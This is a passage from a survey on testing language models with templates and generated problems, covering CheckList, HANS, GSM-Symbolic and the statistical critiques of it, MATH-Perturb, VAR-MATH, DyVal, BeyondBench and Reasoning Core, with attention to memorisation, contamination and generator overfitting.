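HANS tests one task and three suspected shortcuts. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented CheckList, a method and a software tool for testing many kinds of language system. It asks the user to fill in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events and resistance to typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

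- A minimum functionality test consists of simple items with known answers. For sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces negative sentences such as "I didn't love the food".
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline.
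- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The last two types need no reference answers, so a user can apply them to any collection of text. The tool uses a language model to suggest words for the blanks in templates, and the user can then sort the suggestions.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews. The table shows a few failure rates, in percent.

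| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| A different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| An added negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

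Systems from several companies failed the same tests, so the failures are not specific to one model. As with DASH, the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the paper presents selected tests on which models often failed. BERT was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues see this as evidence that ordinary test data can be misleading. The result may also mean that reviewers rarely write the constructions that BERT gets wrong.

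BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" because its training data contained only positive and negative labels.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps people find errors. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many errors they had not known about. In a more controlled study, 18 people in three groups of six spent two hours testing a version of BERT that identifies duplicate questions.

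| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests created | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Errors that participants considered worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Templates multiplied the number of items by about 40, but most of the increase in errors found in this study came from the list of capabilities, which helped participants decide what to test. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could be due to chance.

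Later researchers trained models on such test suites. *Checking HateCheck* (2022), which uses a suite that tests hate speech detection, treats a drop in performance on held-out types of test as a sign that a model has overfitted to the types it trained on. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) found that models improved greatly on the types of test they had trained on, but sometimes got worse on other types and on ordinary data. Some models passed the tests with trivial strategies that were useless on ordinary data. Mixing ordinary examples into the training set prevented this and improved scores on the unfamiliar types, much as ordinary photographs helped when Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on DASH's images.

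### Results for newer models

Few developers now use entailment tests to evaluate language models, as Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues note in *Lost in Inference*. The recent results on HANS come mostly from small or specially fine-tuned models, and they are still poor:

- Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), barely above chance.
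- The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS items. Since only half the items have that label, their accuracy cannot have exceeded 55.3%.
- BERT averaged 9.5% on the misleading lexical-overlap items in *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts and training models to avoid them. The method raised the average to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three training runs, so the instability that McCoy, Min and Linzen found has not gone away.

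These results indicate that training on MNLI still encourages the same shortcuts. They provide little evidence about the largest models, which learn from far more varied text and may have been trained on HANS itself, since it has been public since 2019.

CheckList-style tests cover somewhat stronger models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) altered inputs for sentiment analysis and question answering. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 86% to 94% of the original sentiment items correctly. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the altered items and Gemini 74% to 90%, depending on the capability tested. Each rate is apparently based on only 50 items, so GPT-4o's small drop could be due to chance. Gemini's 13 errors on items about changes over time are less likely to be.

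A much larger experiment, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), tested three commercial models against 36 rules about how an answer should or should not change when the input does. Their answers violated the rules in 18% of about 550,000 comparisons on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%. The rates varied from 0% to 80% between rules, so the average depends heavily on which rules the researchers chose. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the rates may be lower today.

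## GSM-Symbolic: school mathematics problems turned into templates

Templates like those of HANS and CheckList can also generate mathematics word problems, and a program can compute the right answer to each one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates. They concluded that language models imitate the solutions in their training data instead of reasoning. The paper attracted a lot of attention, and other researchers have since disputed much of its evidence.

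### From a problem to a template

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and all the numbers with variables. A program picks the numbers of blocks, animals and rings (x, y and z) from 5 to 99, the answer from 85 to 199 and the total from 100 to 499. It keeps only combinations that satisfy the condition

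x + y + z + answer = total

The table shows the original and two possible instances.

| | Original | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and relative | Sophie, nephew | Maria, cousin | Priya, brother |
| Blocks, animals, rings | 31, 8, 9 | 40, 25, 12 | 87, 64, 93 |
| Total | 62 | 167 | 402 |
| Answer | 62 − 48 = 14 | 167 − 77 = 90 | 402 − 244 = 158 |

Other templates need other conditions, such as one number dividing evenly into another so that the answer is a whole number. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random instances of each template and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

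GSM-Symbolic made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 instances of each. This produced 50 sets of 100 questions, with one version of every problem in each set. The paper tested 25 models, with eight solved problems in the prompt before each question.

### The results of 2024

The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models. The last two columns are for harder versions of the templates.

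| Model | 100 original problems | New versions, average | Standard deviation between sets | Two added clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
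| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse on the new versions. However, their chart measures each drop from the model's score on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B Instruct did slightly better on the new versions than on the 100 problems that the templates came from.

Scores also varied widely between sets. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Changing only the names left Gemma's average at 88.6%, changing only the numbers lowered it to 83.1%, and changing both lowered it to 79.1%.

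Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems harder by adding clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The second takes 25% off any bill above $10, which lowers the answer to $18. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one added clause and to 41.8% with two, while o1-preview's accuracy hardly changed.

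If every added clause carried the same risk of error, each would multiply accuracy by the same factor. For Gemma, the factor was 0.86 for the first added clause and 0.61 for the second, so its accuracy fell faster than a constant risk would predict. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such accelerating declines as a sign of pattern matching, but the second clause may be harder than the first, as the conditional discount is in the phone example.

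The largest drops came from a test called GSM-NoOp, which adds a statement that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra sentence. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 16.2% to 62.5%, but Phi-3-medium's only from 29.4% to 30.2%. Phi-3-medium's small gain fits poorly with their theory, because a model that matches patterns should benefit from eight examples of the right pattern.

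### How much scores vary by chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a post that ICLR Blogposts also published, replied that most of this variation is what chance would produce. If a model answers each of N unrelated questions correctly with probability p, its score has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard deviation of scores across sets of 100 questions is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The model would score between 84% and 96% on about 95% of such sets, even though its ability is the same.

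For Gemma 2 9B's average of 79.1%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points, more than the 3.0 points that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed. The gap between the best and worst sets is also unsurprising, because the highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. That is 13.5 points for Gemma and 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

The observed spread is smaller than the formula predicts because every set contains the same 100 templates. If a model always solved 80 of them and never solved the other 20, it would score exactly 80% on every set. More generally, if pₜ is the model's chance of solving a random instance of template t and p is the average of these chances, then

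variance between sets = [p × (1 − p) − variance of pₜ] ÷ 100

Ivanova and colleagues point out that a model's answers would be the same for every instance only if it never made arithmetic mistakes. This is a good reply where the numbers change, but it does not cover the experiment that changed only the names, in which Gemma's score still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Gemma always chose the most probable next word, so all 50 scores would have been the same if names made no difference. The names therefore affected some of its answers, though the average hardly moved.

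Chance also affects the comparison with the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact even though it came from only 100 questions. By this test, o1-mini's rise from 93.0% to 94.5% is also highly significant.

Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for uncertainty on both sides of the comparison, and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 did worse on the new versions, and Llama 3 8B did better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are doubtful because the table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives each model exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as its instruction-tuned counterpart, which looks like a copying error.

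Taken together, the models still tended to do worse. Ivanova and colleagues compared seven models from different families and found a weakly significant decline (p = 0.047). With seven smaller models instead, the p-value was 0.078. The drops on GSM-NoOp were significant for every model.

Their test for single models ignores the fact that each new question is a version of one of the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and estimated the difficulty of each template separately:

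log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of being a new version + difficulty of the template

They found a significant effect for 8 of the 20 models. That is far fewer than *GSM-Symbolic* implied, but more than the one false alarm you would expect from 20 tests at the 5% level.

### Memorised problems or harder ones

Even a real drop in scores may mean only that the new versions are harder. The Sophie template makes this plausible because it requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, so it cannot produce the original problem.

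Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain additions, then applied these error rates to the three calculations in the Sophie problem. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost across all templates. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated difference was 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template, which may not be typical.

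Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this objection and checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions. They found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the new versions. At these rates, the model would get all the calculations right in a three-calculation problem 96.7% of the time on GSM8K and 95.0% of the time on the new versions. Arithmetic errors would then explain less than two points of Gemma's 7.9-point drop.

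Długosz and colleagues examined the whole dataset. For each question they added up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the original Sophie problem, γ = log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 5.1, and for the two instances in the first table it is 6.3 and 8.3. The researchers confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers overall, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. When they added γ to their statistical model, the effect of being a new version was no longer significant for four of the eight AI models.

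Długosz and colleagues also asked the models to write a short Python program that calculates the answer. Phi-2's drop disappeared with this prompt, which suggests that the model had trouble with arithmetic rather than setting up the solution. The scores of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, dropped only with the original prompt, and large numbers did not seem to be the reason. They attribute these two cases to patterns learned from the training data. With only 100 original problems, though, a drop can persist but no longer be statistically significant.

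Matching the size of the numbers removes only one source of extra difficulty. A more general control is to make the same kind of changes to problems that the model cannot have seen:

memorisation effect = drop on published problems − drop on unseen problems

If the changes make problems harder, both drops will include the effect of that added difficulty, but only the first can also include the loss of a memorised answer. Templates made from a private test such as GSM1k would have allowed this comparison.

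### Small edits that require a new method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this control. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while a hard edit changes only a few words but makes the original method fail.

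Developers are free to train on the training part, so models have probably seen those problems more often than the ones in the test part. The table uses the test part as a substitute for unseen problems.

| Model | Training part, original (%) | Training part, simple edit (%) | Test part, original (%) | Test part, simple edit (%) | Memorisation effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 27.6 |
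| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 7.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 81.7 | 89.6 | 84.3 | 0.3 |

MetaMath had clearly memorised most of the training problems it solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about five points on both parts, which suggests slightly harder problems, although the test problems may have leaked into its training data. There were so few problems that chance could explain the smaller effects in the last column.

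The hard edits lowered every model's score. GPT-4o's fell from 67.0% on the original problems to 39.4% on the hard versions, and o1-mini's fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. Memorisation alone cannot explain these drops because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the hard versions require more advanced mathematics. The researchers therefore read the models' incorrect solutions.

One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit next to each other. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a fixed order and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the hard version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten wrong answers came from applying the original condition instead of the new one.

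Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that such habits caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though the samples are small. A template that changes only names and numbers could not have revealed this weakness, because the old method still solves every version. MATH-Perturb is a fixed, hand-written list of problems because finding edits that defeat the old method took people with training in mathematics.

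### Credit only for solving every version

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) made templates from problems in two American mathematics competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. For example, they replaced the number 1 in a problem about the area of a figure with a variable *a* and wrote the answer as a formula. They generated up to five versions of each problem and calculated two scores. The loose score is the average accuracy over all versions. The strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version.

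| Model | AMC 2023, original (%) | Loose score (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

Yao and colleagues report that six small models' strict scores were on average 47.9% lower than their scores on the original AMC problems. Much of this drop comes from the scoring rule, as with AutoHallusion's success rates. A model that independently solves each version 90% of the time will solve all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The same models' loose scores were about 15% lower than their original scores, which is a fairer estimate of how much they depended on the published numbers.

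The strict score is still useful for judging consistency. If Light-R1's successes on the five versions of a problem were independent, its loose score of 75.8% would give a strict score of about 25%. Its actual strict score was 54.9%, so it tended to solve either all versions of a problem or none. To compare this with the original benchmark, an evaluator could ask each original question five times and require five correct answers.

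Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, teaches reasoning or only superficial habits. Their loose scores do not suggest that this training made the models more dependent on particular numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which did not receive it, lost 14.2 points, while the five small models that received it lost between 1.9 and 11.2.

### Rewritten descriptions of hardware

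If a problem has no numbers to replace, a language model can reword it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RTL-BenchMT* for tests that ask a model to write code for a digital circuit from a description. One language model rewrote each description in four styles, and another checked that the meaning was the same. The researchers count a model as overfitted on a task if it passes with the original description but fails with a rewritten one.

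By this measure, CodeV, a model specially trained to write circuit code, overfitted the most, as its accuracy fell by 9.6% on the rewritten descriptions. Accuracy fell slightly for GPT-4o and DeepSeek but rose by up to 6.1% for Llama, perhaps because some of the rewritten descriptions were clearer.

Passing an original problem and then failing a variant of it is weak evidence of overfitting. A model that passes 70% of the time, whatever the wording, will pass the original and fail the variant in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, and do the reverse just as often. The difference between these two rates is more informative, and it equals the drop in overall score from the originals to the variants.

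Wang and colleagues also looked for mistakes in six of these benchmarks. Engineers confirmed flaws in 4% to 10% of the tasks, such as a required module name that the description never mentioned. All the tested models had consistently failed 99 tasks, and 47 tasks turned out to be flawed, so flawed tasks probably explain a large share of the failures that looked like limits of the models. Correcting the flaws raised GPT-4o's score by up to 3.8 points on one benchmark but lowered it by 1.3 points on another.

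### Training on the templates

Mirzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, generated from 50 templates that they did not use for testing. The model improved slightly on the test templates with one added clause and got worse on those with two. They concluded that more training data was unlikely to improve reasoning, but a result from one small model is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

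The experiment suggests that new templates are a harder test than new numbers. BERT reached 100% on HANS after training on its templates, but Phi-3.5-mini gained little when the test templates were new to it. To measure generator overfitting, the researchers would also have needed to test the model on fresh instances of the training templates and on mathematics problems from another source.

### Results for newer models

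*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a partial repetition of the original study from March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, has not released GSM-NoOp, so the repetition used irrelevant sentences that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 questions. With all of these sentences, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

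GPT-5.5 then judged whether each sentence was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. For example, it accepted a sentence stating that some of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one stating that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the number of points. On the 117 remaining questions, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

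Better models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o lost 32 points in the original study and almost none here. Many of the added sentences were probably ambiguous, and the models reasonably treated them as relevant. But GPT-5.5 may also have removed sentences that a careful person would ignore, leaving only those that are easy for a language model to dismiss. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the same check, it kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, and the drop was still not significant. With 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could go undetected.

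Scores for 2026 models on MATH-Perturb and VAR-MATH are hard to find. In the VAR-MATH study, DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 2025 model, already had a strict score of 96.4% on the AMC problems. The unedited MATH problems are no longer difficult either. Gemini 3 Pro leads Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a ranking based on 500 competition problems, with a score of 96.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

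## Procedural generators of reasoning problems, and training on them

Procedural generators build problems from scratch, whereas the templates in GSM-Symbolic start from problems that people wrote. A generator assembles a random structure, such as a graph or a puzzle grid, computes the answer, and describes the structure in words. Some generators can produce trillions of different problems, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact ones in a test. Developers can also use generators to make training data, and a few research groups have measured what models learn from it.

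### From a graph to a question

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, generated arithmetic problems from trees. Each leaf of a tree is a given number from 1 to 10, and every other node applies an operation to the nodes below it. One of their examples has six nodes:

| Node | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | given | 9 |
| aab | given | 3 |
| aac | aaa + aab | 12 |
| aad | given | 4 |
| aae | square root of aad | 2 |
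| aaf | aac − aae | 10 |

The program writes one sentence for each node, such as "The value of aaa is 9", and then a question about the value of aaf. It calculated every value while building the tree, so it already has the right answer, 10.

DyVal has seven kinds of problem, including linear equations, three forms of logic, and questions about whether a path connects two points in a network. Evaluators can make the problems harder by using larger graphs, linking extra nodes, adding irrelevant descriptions or changing the order of the sentences. With k operations and n possible leaf values, the number of different trees is:

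possible problems = k^(number of operations) × n^(number of leaves)

The table applies this formula to the four difficulty levels for arithmetic, with k = 6 and n = 10. The formula slightly overstates the totals, because a square root uses only one of the nodes below it. The scores are for sentences in their natural order.

| Level | Depth | Operations | Leaves | Possible problems | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) |
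|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 600 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| D2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.16 million | 94.2 | 90.5 |
| D3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1.3 trillion | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| D4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 28 trillion | 79.3 | 72.4 |

Zhu and colleagues put the chance that two D4 problems are identical at about 1 in 1,000 trillion, but their formula gives 1 in 28 trillion.

Four smaller models, including the mathematics model WizardMath-13B, scored 0% on every task. Zhu and colleagues noted that three of the four had done very well on existing benchmarks, and suspected contamination or poor training data. But guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions right, so the zeros suggest that these models failed to give their answers in the required format. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

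### Checking that a problem has a solution

Computing the answer is harder for puzzles. A randomly generated Sudoku may have no solution or several, and a benchmark that stores only one of several solutions will mark the others wrong. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, designed 44 tasks to avoid this problem. For arithmetic and sorting, the program computes the answer directly. For Sudoku and similar puzzles, it runs a constraint solver, which searches systematically for every arrangement that satisfies the rules:

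- If there is no solution, the program discards the puzzle.
- If there is exactly one, that solution becomes the reference answer.
- If there are several, the program lists them all and accepts any of them. For example, there are two ways to place four queens on a 4 × 4 board so that none attacks another, and a model gets credit for either.

The program also checks whether the answer will fit within the model's output limit. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. At about 12 tokens per move, eight disks require about 255 × 12 = 3,060 tokens. If the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's limit, the program makes the puzzle smaller. This prevents a model from failing only because it ran out of space, but a model with a low limit may get easier puzzles than other models.

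Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5 scored 71.7% with tools and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.2%. Models typically solved 80% to 90% of 4 × 4 Sudokus but fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 ones.

The paper also claims that models that score over 90% on tests such as GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. But the supporting chart compares ordinary benchmarks with the hardest puzzles in BeyondBench, which are not really equivalent to school mathematics.

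### When a fresh problem is not an unseen one

A problem can be fresh, in the sense that the evaluator has only just generated it, and still be in the training data. Consider a template with three blanks, each filled with a number from 1 to 20. It has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible instances. If a developer trains on 100,000 random samples from it, the share of instances that never appear is about:

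e^(−training samples ÷ possible problems) = e^(−12.5) = 0.0000037

On average, 8,000 × 0.0000037 = 0.03 instances are missing from the training data, so there is about a 97% chance that none are missing. An evaluator who then generates 500 new problems is almost certainly testing the model on problems from its training data.

The next table applies the same formula to other generators, always with 100,000 training samples.

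| Generator | Possible problems | Fresh problems already seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| DyVal arithmetic, D1 | 600 | 100% |
| Three numbers from 1 to 20 | 8,000 | 99.9996% |
| Five settings with ten values each | 100,000 | 63% |
| DyVal arithmetic, D2 | 2.16 million | 4.5% |
| DyVal arithmetic, D4 | 28 trillion | 0.0000004% |

The example in the third row has 100,000 configurations, so a model could memorise them, and a million training samples would cover more than 99.99% of them. The example comes from ICLR Blogposts' *The Illusion of Mastery*, which recommends generated tests, arguing that an endless stream of new tasks makes rote memorisation "mathematically impossible".

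Srivastava and colleagues claim that every task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. They calculate that even if the training data contained 10¹² problems, the chance that a given test problem was among them would be below 1 in 1,000. For two tasks, however, the paper's examples give only 10¹² possible problems. The same calculation then sets no useful limit on that chance, although no realistic training set contains a trillion puzzles of one type.

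The random seed, the number from which a program derives all its random choices, is a more practical weakness. Srivastava and colleagues used the seed 42 throughout so that others could reproduce their results. Developers who run the public program with that seed and the same settings should get the same problems, along with the answers. A large problem space protects a benchmark only if evaluators change the seed.

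A large problem space may also consist mostly of near-copies. *BeyondBench* guarantees in its ICLR 2026 abstract, among other things, that the program can turn a problem into an equivalent one that looks new. Swapping the digits of a Sudoku, for instance, yields 9! = 362,880 versions that a solver can complete with the same steps. Srivastava and colleagues say they protect only against memorising exact problems. They count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which their benchmark is meant to measure.

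But a model can also learn patterns in the generator's output that are not problem-solving strategies. In DyVal's arithmetic problems, the given numbers always lie between 1 and 10 and the question is always about the top of the tree. A model can exploit the proportion of each answer too. On a balanced set of true-or-false questions about paths in a network, GPT-3.5 answered "true" every time and so scored 50%. If 60% of the correct answers had been "true", always answering "true" would have scored 60%, even on newly generated problems with the same mix of answers.

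### Publishing some seeds and hiding others

An independent researcher created PARAMETR-Bench to try to measure leakage from a generated benchmark directly. Its programs simulate scientific data, such as measurements of galaxies, for the model to analyse. In 2026 the researcher published four seeds and the data they produce, in the hope that developers would collect them for training, and kept a second set of seeds private. Four models from that year have been tested on both sets. The experiment has no result yet, because the researcher plans to test later models in about a year.

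If the public data leak into a later model, its score on the public seeds should rise relative to its score on the private ones:

item overfitting = (public − private, later model) − (public − private, first models)

The second bracket corrects for the possibility that one set is slightly harder, which matters because each set has only 16 tasks (four seeds for each of four simulations). If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between the sets' average scores would have a standard error of about 7 points (20 × √(2 ÷ 16)), so a modest leak could easily go unnoticed.

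Even a much larger version could not detect generator overfitting, because training on the output of other seeds would raise the scores on both sets alike. To test whether the model had become better at analysing data, the researcher would need tasks from another source, such as real galaxy measurements that another team had prepared.

### Fine-tuning on DyVal

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on DyVal problems with worked solutions, and their tests included some from outside DyVal. For the tree-based tasks, they generated four training sets of 500 examples from trees three levels deep, then tested the model on trees four levels deep.

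The model improved on all seven tasks. It did much better on two of the logic tasks and on questions about paths, but large gaps remained in mathematics and in reasoning backwards from a conclusion. It also improved on six benchmarks from other sources, two each in mathematics, logic and algorithms. The mathematics benchmarks included GSM8K, and the algorithm benchmarks required dynamic programming, a technique absent from the training data.

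Zhu and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from similarities between the tests. A GSM8K problem, for example, can be written as a tree with two or three levels, much like DyVal's arithmetic problems. The worked solutions may also have taught the model to write out its steps, which would help on most reasoning tests. Training a second copy of Llama 2 on worked solutions to unrelated problems would have shown how much this mattered. The paper's text does not give the size of the gains, so they cannot be compared with the gains on DyVal itself.

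### Four collections of generators compared

In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment. They wrote 50 generators covering mathematics, formal proofs, planning, games, tables, code and other areas, and compared them with three existing collections. One was Reasoning Gym, more than 100 generators that Stojanovski and colleagues released in 2025, mainly for reinforcement learning. The others were SynLogic (logic puzzles) and Procedural Warmup (abstract symbol problems).

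They trained four small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text and ordinary instructions. In each experimental run, problems from one collection replaced 20% of the training text. A control run had the same number of training steps but no generated problems, so any difference should be due to the replacement.

The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over five runs. DROP consists of questions about a passage, many of which require counting or arithmetic. LogiQA tests logic, and ARC-Challenge tests school science. BBH is a varied set of difficult tasks, and the results here cover only the algorithmic ones. The last column covers general knowledge.

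| Generated problems | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH, algorithmic | MMLU, selected subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

Reasoning Core improved all the scores, but only the gain on DROP is large. Its other gains on the reasoning tests, between 0.6 and 1.7 points, are each a little over two standard errors. Reasoning Gym helped on DROP and general knowledge but lowered the BBH score by almost 3 points. The other two collections lowered more of the reasoning scores than they raised.

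The choice of metric can reverse the conclusion. The smaller models got too few questions right for accuracy to be informative, so Sileo and colleagues mostly used the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer:

improvement = 100 × (1 − NLL with generated problems ÷ NLL without them)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log of that probability. If the probability rises from 25% to 30%, the NLL falls by about 13%, from 1.39 to 1.20. On the algorithmic BBH tasks, SynLogic improved NLL by 2.8% and Procedural Warmup by 2.0%, although both lowered accuracy. This can happen if the correct answer becomes more likely on questions that the model still gets wrong.

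The results also depended on the model. When Sileo and colleagues trained two closely related models on single tasks from Reasoning Core, 84% of the pairwise rankings of tasks by usefulness were the same for both. The figure dropped to 67% when they compared the smaller of the two with a model from another family. For SynLogic it was 35%, less than the 50% that random rankings would give. Longer training could also change the ranking of whole collections.

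After brief training on single tasks from Reasoning Gym, a 360-million-parameter model scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on 6 of 95 tasks and at most 0.05 on 45. Training on the tasks with intermediate scores helped most on other tests. The finding most relevant to generator overfitting is that tasks with nearly perfect scores did not help more, and possibly helped less, although the 95% interval for that difference starts at about zero. Sileo and colleagues suggest that a model can master a task with a narrow range of answers without learning anything widely useful. A high score on fresh problems is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has improved on other tasks.

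Sileo and colleagues' results also raise a question about DyVal's use of worked solutions. For parsing and route-finding, they trained models to reproduce each step of a correct algorithm. These models did worse on development tests than models trained on the answer alone, even with the same training budget.

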